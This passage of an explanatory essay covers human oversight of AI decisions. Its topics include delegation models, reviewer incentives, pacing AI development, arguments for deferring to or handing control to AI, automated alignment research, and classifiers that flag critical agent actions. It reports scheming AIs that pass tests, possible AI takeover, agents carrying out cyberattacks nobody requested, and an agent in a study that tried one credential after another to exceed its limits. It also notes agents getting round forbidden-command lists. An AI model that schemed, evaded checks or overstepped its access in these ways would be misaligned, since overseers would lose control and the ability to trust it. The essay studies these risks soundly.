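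| Chance that the minister knows (E) | Cases in which the AI decides | Minister's gain if α = 1 | Minister's gain if α = 0.5 | Minister's gain if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18% | 98% | 89% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 95% | 73% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 92% | 56% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 91% | 48% | 14% |

The minister has the same formal authority in every row. E may fall because she has too many decisions to make. Aghion and Tirole describe principals who approve many inferior projects because they are overloaded. They also show that a principal investigates less when the decision is urgent.

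The model also supports a good reply to this worry, which is that losing real authority does people serious harm only to the extent that the AI's aims differ from theirs. If the AI's interests match the minister's exactly, the fall in E from 0.8 to 0.05 reduces her gain only from 98% to 91%. If their interests mostly differ, the same fall reduces it from 82% to 14%.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a firm always does best with a somewhat overloaded principal, because an agent investigates more when the principal is less likely to overrule the recommendation. This benefit probably doesn't apply to AI, because an AI may investigate just as thoroughly however often people overrule it.

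The reply is less reassuring if the minister doesn't know α. Suppose the burden of investigating is B × E²/2, so that each further increase in E adds more to it than the last. Her best choice is E = 1 − αe. If she believes that α is 0.9, she sets E at 0.19, and the AI decides in 73% of cases. If α is really 0.3, she gets 41% of B. If she had known the true figure, she would have set E at 0.73 and got 80%. Both percentages are before subtracting the burden of investigating. Because she trusts the AI, she checks less, so she has fewer chances to discover that her trust was misplaced.

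An uninformed principal still has some power if the agent can provide evidence that she can verify. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one project would cause the principal a loss. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows that its proposal isn't that project. Similarly, the minister could demand proof that the recommended site doesn't flood, even if she can't tell which of the remaining sites is best.

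The model assumes that the principal can learn the truth through effort. In practice, the minister might also use AI to investigate, and see only the sites and figures that the AI selected. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux warns that people could lose control gradually, in a way that feels convenient, until AI has shaped every option put before them. The minister would then feel well informed even though E was close to zero.

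### Loss of incentive

Reviewers also need an incentive to check. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found a "human-AI contracting paradox": as AI becomes more reliable, an organisation has to pay more to keep people checking it. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

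Suppose a reviewer would need at least £5 to make the effort of reading a proposal carefully. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the AI's mistakes, and a careless one approves everything. If the employer pays a bonus for each mistake caught, careful reading is worthwhile for the reviewer only if:

AI's error rate × 80% × bonus ≥ £5

The bonus therefore has to rise as mistakes become rarer. The table compares the cost of the bonus with the cost of paying the same amount for every correct result.

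| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus that works | Expected cost per review, paying for caught mistakes | Expected cost per review, paying for correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £62.50 | £5 | £61 |
| 1% | £625 | £5 | £624 |
| 0.1% | £6,250 | £5 | £6,249 |
| 0.01% | £62,500 | £5 | £62,499 |

Paying a bonus for each caught mistake costs the employer an average of £5 per review however rare mistakes are, because the bonus rises in proportion as they become rarer. But at the lowest error rate, a reviewer who completes 90 reviews a week would see a mistake only about once every two years. Few people would keep reading carefully that long for the chance of a single bonus, even a large one.

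Paying reviewers for correct results is much more expensive. When the AI is rarely wrong, even a careless reviewer's results are almost all correct, so the employer pays the full amount for nearly every review to make a slight improvement worth the reviewer's effort. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated schemes may slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on the accuracy of the results, the payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

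According to the Wharton article, an organisation facing this problem may reasonably delay using better AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. In Athey, Bryan and Gans's model, a better AI can also leave a firm worse off, but the employee's effort comes from holding authority rather than from pay.

Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes among the AI's real output and paying reviewers a bonus for catching them. Suppose the employer plants a mistake in 2% of proposals and pays £312.50 for each one caught. A reviewer who reads carefully then earns an average of £5 per proposal, even if the AI itself never makes a mistake. A reviewer with 90 proposals a week would see about two planted mistakes, which is often enough to keep them alert.

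Planting mistakes for reviewers to catch works only if they can't tell the planted mistakes from real ones. Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, making a computer fail more often to keep its operators attentive, because the operators would stop trusting it. Reviewers are less likely to lose trust in the AI if they know that their employer plants some of the mistakes. Mistakes are easier to plant in a stream of similar benefit claims than in a one-off decision, such as whether to sign a treaty.

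In the models, reviewers weigh only pay against effort, but a doctor checking an AI's prescription also cares about the patient. The Wharton article argues that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but a mathematical result about pay can't show how much effort norms produce. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies the further possibility that workers misjudge how capable the AI is and so put in the wrong amount of effort.

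The incentive problem is less serious for a critical core than for routine work. At an error rate of 0.01%, a careful review is worth £5 if a mistake would do more than £62,500 of harm, and mistakes in a critical core could easily do that much. But if the employer could pay only for correct results, the harm would have to exceed about £780 million for careful review to be worthwhile. An organisation that relies on a critical core therefore needs to know who caught which mistakes.

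### Limiting what AI may do

The most direct way to keep up with AI would be to delegate only as much as people can follow. To review every decision properly, the company with 10 million decisions a week would need about 111,000 reviewers instead of 100, or it would have to give up nearly all of its agents' work. Most people who hold this view instead propose limiting the kinds of AI that people use or how quickly AI improves.

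Bainbridge suggested that if operators have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. For processes that can fail within seconds, people are too slow to respond, so engineers need a reliable automatic response. If they can't provide one, and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

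In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for a similar prohibition on one type of AI. They rank systems by how much the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces output for a program that people wrote. At higher levels, it chooses which of the program's functions to run and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs its own code, so the system rather than a human is in control. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can do this beyond predefined constraints, and warn that such an agent could override human control.

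The paper bases this conclusion on a review of AI products and research, which assessed benefits and risks to values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. The review found that risks to people increase as users give up control, partly because one inaccuracy can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool and then make a series of further errors. Some benefits also increase with autonomy, such as when an agent helps a blind person use a busy staircase. The paper supports semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

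This line has since become difficult to apply, because coding agents such as Claude Code now routinely write and run new code. Whether they count as fully autonomous depends on their constraints, such as which folders they can access, and users can often loosen these. The proposal is therefore more useful as a demand for firm constraints than as a ban on AI that writes its own code.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a broader limit in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He wants people to build "Tool AI" and, at least for now, not to build systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. A program that plays Go better than any human would be acceptable, because it can do nothing else. He also wants people to stay closely involved in what AI systems do and not delegate key decisions to them. An autonomous system would also need guaranteed limits on what it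 can do, with an estimated probability of failure and a reason to believe the estimate. Makers of other safety-critical equipment already have to estimate how often it will fail. Aguirre hopes mathematical proofs could eventually provide such guarantees for AI, for example that people can always shut a system down.

Aguirre thinks people could get almost everything they want from Tool AI, but admits that cures for disease would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He argues that waiting is still better, because people can build more powerful AI later, once they know how to make it safe, while a disaster caused by rushing might be permanent. The argument is strong if the risk of disaster is substantial and waiting reduces it, but people who die during the wait would never receive the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that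 his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

### Slowing AI down

Amodei nevertheless argued in that September essay that companies should improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His main concern is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. The company says that this hasn't happened yet, but that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If total review time had stayed the same, each line would get an eighth as much review. Amodei's other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had told them to pursue.

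In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation that includes a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model that advances the state of the art to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could become longer. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

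Waiting two weeks or three months before a model can influence its successor gives people time to study it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this could raise E, the probability that the person delegating becomes informed, without permanently reducing what people delegate. It does so only if people use the time to investigate and the wait is long enough for them to find what matters.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait Anthropic has committed to absurdly short. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. He supposes that Claude will go through six more generations once AI self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the proposed law, would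 add 12 to 18 months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so the law might provide roughly the time he wants, but Anthropic's commitment would not. Even these totals are probably too high, because older models can continue the research during each wait.

Waiting also lets rivals who don't wait catch up. A developer six months ahead of such a rival would lose its lead after two waits of 90 days, or after 13 waits of 14 days. A company may therefore be able to adopt a short wait alone, but need a law requiring its competitors to wait too before it adopts a longer one. A national law wouldn't bind developers in other countries, and Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

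Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for the AI Futures Project, accepts that foreign rivals matter but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious about negotiating. If China refused an agreement and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Lifland and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. If it takes a year or two, waiting a few months per model might be enough, but if it takes many years, a country that slowed down while its rivals kept going would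 lose its lead before the work was done.

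## The view that trustworthy AI should take over nearly all decisions

Slowing AI development gives people more time, but perhaps not enough to make AI safe by themselves. Some researchers therefore want AI to do most of the safety work, and make most of the decisions involved, once people have good reason to trust it. They consider this handover dangerous but probably unavoidable. Other writers would welcome it because they expect AI to make better decisions than people. The two groups disagree about how capable the AI should be and which decisions people should keep.

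### Deferring because people can't keep up

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, holds this view reluctantly. He defines deferring to AIs as letting them do virtually all the work of building safe successors, dealing with outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and making strategic decisions. Under full deference, people rely on AI for everything and have no safeguards to stop it if it turns against them. Reliance and the lack of safeguards can both be partial. For instance, a company might let AI plan its research but still decide for itself when to train a more powerful model.

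Greenblatt expects that developers who avoid deferring to AI will at first become uncompetitive and later be unable to avoid it. If AIs work at 50 times human speed, a committee that takes a week over a question holds up about a year's worth of work. Safeguards also stop working against a sufficiently capable AI. He still thinks that deferring in a hurry carries huge risks, and would much prefer people to have more time.

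If people defer to AIs, Greenblatt wants them to choose AIs only slightly more capable than is needed to automate safety research and strategy, and no more capable overall than top human experts. More capable AIs are harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal while appearing loyal.

Smarter AIs would finish the work sooner, but Greenblatt thinks this matters little because people would take longer to prepare than the AIs would take to do the work. Suppose people need six months to prepare for work that would then take them two years. AIs working 20 times as fast as people would finish that work in about five weeks, and AIs working 500 times as fast would finish it in a day and a half. Including preparation, this would take just over seven months with the slower AIs and about six with the faster ones. The slower AIs could also study whether to hand over to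 more capable ones.

The first AIs only need to be good enough to make each generation more trustworthy than the one before. Greenblatt guesses that AIs that start out good enough would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of only about a month over other dangers. He is fairly confident that this self-correcting process is possible, but admits that nobody knows how good the first AIs must be.

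Greenblatt would still have people decide longer-term questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth, while the AIs handle the dangerous period. He wants the AIs to remain "corrigible" to a group of humans, meaning that they obey the group, tell it the truth and let it change their instructions.

### What evidence people would need

Greenblatt wants developers to rule out anything that would make tests of behaviour misleading before they rely on them. A scheming AI would behave well in a test, and so might an AI that recognised the test or one that somebody had secretly trained to misbehave later.

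Developers could then remove a field's recent discoveries from an AI's training data and see whether it rediscovers them. They could compare its work with research that safety organisations have never published, or give it an easy opportunity to cheat. They could also run a long trial. If AIs were going to work alone for five months at 50 times human speed, each would do about 21 years of human work, and a one-month trial would cover about four of those years. But people might need months or years to check its results. Greenblatt expects such tests to give developers useful guidance but not high assurance.

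Flawed AIs could still be an improvement, because human employees also leak secrets, make mistakes and approve work they haven't read. A developer could therefore require the AIs to be more capable than the people they would replace at every part of the job, and at least as trustworthy for as long as the job lasts. Greenblatt similarly suggests aiming for a result as acceptable as if a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers had done the work. Months of working with the AIs could show that they are more capable than the employees. Showing that they will stay trustworthy is harder, because a scheming AI would also behave well for those months.

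In a comment on Kokotajlo's draft, *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Greenblatt adds that the AIs must be not only loyal but also wise enough to handle questions whose answers nobody can easily check, and must really try to answer them well. He thinks these two requirements may be harder to meet than ensuring that AIs don't seek power for themselves.

He would not always wait until the AIs met all these requirements, because the decision also depends on the alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deferring to the AIs now carries a 30% risk of disaster, and that six more months of work would reduce it to 20%. During those months a less careful rival might take the lead, which would raise the risk to 60%. If the chance of the rival taking the lead is 15%, the total risk of waiting is 26%, so the developer should wait. If that chance is 30%, the total is 32%, and the developer should defer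 now.

Pressure from a rival can justify deferring to an AI that has not earned trust, even though the pressure does not make the AI more trustworthy. Greenblatt accepts this, and thinks it could be right to give up control despite a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. Kokotajlo agrees that the alternatives might be worse, but objects to treating such a handover as reasonable just because it will probably happen. A developer under pressure would have to estimate both the risk of scheming and the risks of the alternatives, and might easily exaggerate the danger from its rivals.

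### Handing over because AI would decide better

A philosophy blogger, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, makes the case for handing over willingly, with three arguments:

- Virtue: developers can train AI to be honest and compassionate, while evolution shaped people without regard to morality.
- Competence: superintelligent AI would be better at very hard decisions, such as how to divide the resources of space or stop a small group from threatening everyone.
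- Speed: some threats may develop faster than any human can respond.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog says that today's models are already friendlier and more reflective than people, and would probably prefer a more coherent version of Claude to most presidents as a decision-maker. But friendly conversation is weak evidence of how an AI would use power, and the blogger agrees that nobody should hand over decisions to AI until it is reasonably clear that the friendliness is real.

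Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if people took AI's advice but kept the final decision, they would ignore the advice when it mattered most. Past societies committed terrible wrongs that seemed normal to them, and ours probably does too, perhaps by neglecting the suffering of wild animals. On this view, most people would carry on as before even if an AI pointed this out, so giving them a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

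Carlsen's chess results show his skill because chess players agree that the aim is to win, but no such record can show that an AI is better at choosing what a society should value. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a philosophically skilled AI is more likely than people to find objective moral truths if they exist, and that otherwise it should follow a compromise between the views people would hold after careful reflection. For example, if half of them would end up caring only about total welfare, that view would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament. But people would still have to trust the AI's account of what they would conclude.

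Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions.

| Condition | What people should look for first |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Good behaviour even when the AI has a real chance to misbehave, or a reliable way to read its motives |
| Philosophical aptitude | Professional philosophers judge it better than the best humans at philosophy |
| No lock-in | It keeps revising its values in response to new evidence |
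| Coherence | Its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | It is far more intelligent than people |
| Testing | It has succeeded at lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then advised people on critical ones |

These conditions are demanding, and some of them conflict. If an AI keeps revising its values after the handover, it may no longer hold the values that were tested. People would have to trust its process for revising values as well as the values it held when tested, and that process takes longer to observe.

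Bentham's Bulldog would give AI most decisions only once it is immensely more intelligent than people, while Greenblatt wants to defer to AI before then. Greenblatt's AIs would follow human orders and only have to get people safely through a dangerous period. He would leave questions of value to people, whereas Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to settle them. Greenblatt also considered building an AI that directly pursues good outcomes instead of obeying people, and judged this substantially riskier. Someone can therefore accept Greenblatt's whole argument and still reject Bentham's Bulldog's view.

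### Trusting too early and deciding too late

Kokotajlo expects most of those in charge of powerful AI to hand off trust too early and decisions too late. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, he describes a possible "worst of both worlds" period. AIs would control their own data centres and improve themselves, so they could take over the world if they tried. Meanwhile, problems they could solve would continue because people hadn't put them in charge of solving them.

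Both mistakes can happen at once because the incentives for the two handoffs differ. A company that lets AIs run its computers and design their successors benefits immediately and doesn't have to announce the handoff. A minister who lets an AI make policy visibly gives up power. Greenblatt sees a similar bias against deferring to AI, which sounds scarier than training a more powerful model, even though the company may already have taken most of the risk by training it. A company may also not want a wise and honest AI, which might tell staff that the company is being reckless.

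Once AIs can take over, requiring human approval gives little protection against disloyal ones, because they can ignore the requirement. But it still causes delay. If an AI designs a vaccine in a day and officials take six weeks to approve it, people may die during those weeks whether or not the AI is loyal.

Approval still protects people from an AI that obeys them but has different aims, since they can refuse its proposals. So Kokotajlo isn't confident that the period would be a mistake. Waiting to trust the AI is a mistake only if it would choose roughly what people want, or better. When the evidence of its loyalty is weak, trusting it early is a gamble, even if it later turns out to be loyal.

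### Work that is hard to check

Under either version, people would rely on AI for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Eventually they would also rely on AIs to judge the safety of the AIs' own successors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could end in catastrophe even if no AI is scheming.

The four researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a plan inspired by earlier ones from Joe Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Jan Leike. People and the current generation of AIs study the next generation and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the new AIs go into service and help assess the generation after them.

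Some parts of this research are easy to check. For example, people can test whether a program runs. But Bowkis and colleagues focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgement is systematically wrong, such as working out what a laboratory test of honesty implies about an AI with real power, or combining many pieces of evidence that may share a mistake.

Passing many studies is weaker evidence that an AI is loyal if the studies might share a false assumption. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a new AI is scheming, then runs ten studies. A loyal AI would pass them all, and a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent and the AI passes all ten, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the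 same false assumption, in which case any AI would pass, the same results lower the probability only to about 9%.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the AI being tested. AIs with the same training are also likely to make the same errors, so having a second one check the first helps less than it seems to.

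Science usually recovers from errors like these. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct their errors in time, because people could put a dangerous AI into service before anyone finds the mistake in its safety assessment. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the same institute, suggests that this could also make alignment research slower to automate than research that makes AI more capable. Developers can safely test whether a model has become better at mathematics by giving it problems, but it would be dangerous to let a model have a chance to seize power just to see whether it would.

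Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, though he thinks failure is quite possible. He distinguishes empirical research, which experiments can test, from conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it. People have a good record of judging experimental science and a much weaker one in fields like philosophy. He would automate empirical research first, then use a huge amount of it to develop better ways of checking conceptual research. For example, AIs could study how to detect scheming, or whether good behaviour on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.

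Carlsmith also points out that automating alignment research doesn't require people to withdraw from it. AIs could match the best human experts at research while people evaluate the work as it appears and step in only if they find a problem. He wants to try this mainly because human researchers are few and slow, so they may not solve alignment in time if AI rapidly improves itself.

Evidence for his first step came in August 2026 from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study in which automated researchers worked on ten known failures. The human comparison group had 28 members, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the failure they worked on. Anthropic says such failures suit automation partly because public benchmarks can measure many of them, including deception. According to the study's discussion, the results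 may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The study therefore supports automating measurable work but doesn't answer Bowkis and colleagues' objection about other work.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies and find problems with both. Developers could train AI on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but they would need to judge the hard tasks to confirm that it had. They could also divide a hard task into parts that people can judge, but some parts would still need difficult judgements, and somebody would have to combine the answers without overlooking shared mistakes. The researchers suggest practising on questions that only experts can answer, to see which methods help non-experts reach the right answer.

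Greenblatt suggests that developers train several versions of an AI, some under careful supervision and some under deliberately poor supervision, and compare how they behave. If poor supervision makes little difference, developers have some reason to expect good behaviour on tasks that nobody can supervise well. He also replies to the objection that AI can't be relied on for questions that divide human experts. He argues that people doing the research themselves would face the same disagreements, so the disagreements are no reason to prefer people to AI. This is a fair reply about disagreement, but it doesn't address mistakes that AIs share and people can't see.

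Until someone closes these gaps, the objection supports partial deference. AI would do the research that experiments can check, and people would make the final judgement on whether the next generation of AI is safe. They might judge badly, but they could refuse to approve it when they didn't understand the evidence. Greenblatt would agree to this arrangement as long as people had time for it.

### The loss of people's say

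Even if a handover produced better decisions, most people would have no real say in them. The same objection applies to a benevolent dictator. The objection is weaker against Greenblatt's version because his AIs answer to a group of humans, though people outside that group may have no more say than before.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that democracies already hand decisions to elected representatives and don't let children vote. People could also make a deal in which humans control the solar system and AI decides what happens in the rest of space. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that digital minds may one day be most of the beings with interests at stake, perhaps vastly outnumbering humans. If they can suffer, excluding them from politics would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. Giving them political rights would lead to them making nearly all decisions without anyone overthrowing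 a government.

A general handover differs in an important way from the cases of representatives and children, because people might never get their say back. Voters can remove a representative, and children grow up and get the vote. Political rights for AIs would also mean that whoever owns the computers could make more voters by copying AIs. The deal over space is a stronger reply, since it leaves people in charge of what most of them care about. But it would last only as long as the AIs chose to keep it, because they would control nearly all the resources.

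The argument from numbers depends on whether digital minds can have experiences, which nobody knows. Even if they can, the argument shows only that somebody should protect their interests, and people could do that by law without handing the government to AI. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would, given how they have treated outsiders and animals. That worry is reasonable, but people would also choose and train the AIs that took over. If they cared too little about digital minds to protect them by law, they might not build an AI that would protect them.

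### Taking the decisions back

A handover would be less dangerous if people could reverse it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a legal process for taking power back, like a constitutional convention, at least if the handover comes early. To prevent a company or government from using the AI to seize power, the leading developers' models might also have to agree on a plan before anyone carried it out.

People could use a legal process to replace loyal AIs whose decisions they disliked, but it would not help against AIs strong enough to disobey it. People would also need to have kept the skills to run things themselves.

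Bentham's Bulldog objects that keeping humans in power can be irreversible too, since people have locked in harmful institutions for centuries. That is true, but people who keep power can usually still hand it over later, and they can't take it back from a disloyal AI. This is a reason to wait, unless waiting makes a disaster or a permanent human dictatorship more likely.

Greenblatt would have the AIs continually assess how well deference was going and bring people back in if that seemed better than the alternatives. But he also recognizes that if the AIs were better than people at managing the danger, and nobody could slow the competition down, letting them repair their own mistakes could be safer than stopping them. People might then keep the power to take decisions back but have good reason not to use it, even when things were going wrong.

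## Whether the critical decisions can be recognised in advance

Agents make millions of decisions, so people can keep the critical ones only if a sorter, which may be a rule or a program, picks them out. People never see the critical decisions it overlooks. Two rates describe how well a sorter works. Its miss rate is the share of critical decisions it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of routine decisions it flags.

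### Four ways to sort decisions

The simplest way to sort decisions in advance is with a fixed list of actions. A list of permitted actions tends to fail by stopping useful work, because it blocks everything else. A list of forbidden actions fails by letting through whatever its writers didn't think of. Claude Code's automatic mode uses both kinds. The agent may always read and search files. Anthropic explains that an organisation's own rules to deny an action, or to ask a person first, apply before any AI judges the action.

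An agent can often get round a list of forbidden commands without meaning to. If the list forbids the command that deletes a folder, the agent may still be able to run a short program that deletes the same folder. Whoever writes the list also decides what it restricts, and may care more about avoiding interruptions than about protection. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let the agent run practically any program without asking. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores rules this broad.

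A list also needs something to enforce it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents given their limits in a written rules file. In some runs, a gate also blocked any request that crossed the limits. Agents made such requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate stopped them all. It blocked one agent seven times as it tried one credential after another, including an administrator's from a backup file. Without a gate, agents that had only a neutral file crossed the limits in 4 of 60 runs. These numbers are small and the study is inconclusive, but an agent that keeps trying credentials is a good reason not to rely on written rules alone.

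A threshold can cover actions that nobody thought to list, because it sends people any decision whose stakes exceed a set level or whose effects nobody could undo. But if a company requires approval only for payments over £1,000, an agent can make 50 payments of £900 and spend £45,000 without asking anyone. A cap on the weekly total would prevent this. Irreversibility is harder to judge because it depends on facts outside the action. Deleting a database does little harm if there is a working backup, but may ruin a company if there isn't. Whoever estimates the stakes therefore has more control over which decisions reach people than whoever sets the threshold. If the agent makes the estimate, it can keep a decision from people by rating the stakes too low.

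Developers can also train an AI to ask when it is unsure, as in learning to defer. This takes little extra work because the AI already knows the context. But the AI being checked decides when to ask, so this method misses mistakes that the AI makes with confidence. Anthropic gives four reasons why a coding agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may go further than the user wanted in trying to help, misunderstand what the action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. In the first three cases the agent may have no doubts, and in the last it would have a reason to hide them.

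The remaining method is to have a second AI pick out the critical decisions, as Claude Code's classifier does. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, then a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter has flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the filter alone raised false alarms on 8.5%, and the two stages together on 0.4%. But the slower stage also cleared some dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages.

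In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without giving it permission to overwrite the shared history. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. The developer controls most of this test, and the organisation using it decides which websites and data stores the classifier should treat as trusted.

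### What people would receive

Take the company whose agents make 10 million decisions a week. Suppose 1,000 of these are critical, and a second AI catches 95% of the critical decisions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each week:

- It flags 950 critical decisions and misses 50.
- It flags 9,999 of the 9,999,000 routine decisions.
- People receive 10,949 cases, of which 8.7% are critical.

The sorter wrongly flags only one routine decision in 1,000, but routine decisions outnumber critical ones by almost 10,000 to one, so more than nine in ten of the cases people receive are false alarms. For half of the flagged cases to be critical, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0095%.

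The company's 100 reviewers can complete 9,000 reviews a week, so they can't read all these cases. If they took them in random order, they would reach about 781 of the critical decisions and leave 169 waiting, more than three times as many as the sorter missed. The company would need another 22 reviewers to read every case.

The table compares this sorter with the rates Anthropic measured for its classifier. Those rates come from coding agents, so applying them to all of a company's decisions is only an illustration.

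| Sorter | Critical decisions missed | False alarms | Share of flagged cases that are critical | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example (5% missed, 0.1% false alarms) | 50 | 9,999 | 8.7% | 122 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone (6.6%, 8.5%) | 66 | 849,915 | 0.1% | 9,454 |
| Both of Anthropic's stages (17%, 0.4%) | 170 | 39,996 | 2.0% | 454 |

Claude Code avoids most of this reviewing because a blocked agent usually looks for a safer way to do its task and only sometimes asks the user. A false alarm then means the agent has to try again, but it takes none of a reviewer's time. This works well for code, where there is often another way to get the same result. It would help less with a decision like whether to approve a large loan.

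The 50 missed decisions a week add up to 2,600 a year. Most would turn out well, since the AI can get a critical decision right without review. If it gets 1% of critical decisions wrong, 26 grave mistakes a year would escape review, compared with 520 if people reviewed nothing. This assumes that reviewers read every flagged case and catch every mistake in it. Whether 26 is acceptable depends on the kind of mistake. A company might survive 26 lawsuits a year, but 26 regional blackouts would be too many for an electricity grid.

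### Estimating what the sorter missed

A company won't know that its sorter missed 50 decisions. To find out, people have to review a random sample of the decisions the sorter didn't flag. If two decisions in a sample of 1,000 should have been flagged, the best estimate is that 0.2% of all the unflagged decisions should have been.

A sample with no errors is harder to interpret, because the true error rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance that n reviews find nothing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

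(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 reviews without an error, for example, people can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

This is reassuring when errors are fairly common. But the company's 50 missed decisions are spread among almost 10 million unflagged ones, about one in 200,000. If the reviewers spent all their time checking random unflagged decisions, 9,000 a week, they would find a missed one about every 22 weeks. A week's sample with no errors would give an upper bound of 0.033%, or about 3,300 missed decisions. There are only 1,000 critical decisions, so the sample couldn't show that the sorter was better than useless. To show that it missed fewer than 50 a week, the reviewers would have to check about 600,000 decisions without finding a miss, which would take 67 weeks.

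They could find misses faster by sampling the decisions that the sorter came closest to flagging. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed decisions are among the 100,000 unflagged ones with the highest risk scores. Reviewing 9,000 of those a week would find three or four misses, enough for a rough estimate within a month or two. These reviews would not find the other ten, because the sorter rated them as safe.

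### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah, announced in October 2026, reduces human review in stages as evidence about an AI accumulates. Adults can use an app from Nolla Health to get a first prescription for acne without seeing a doctor. The pilot begins by limiting the AI to a fixed list of preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and the AI doesn't treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

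ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For up to 500 patients in the next stage, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a sample of cases, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates. The company describes a 10% sample each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology reports weekly sampling.

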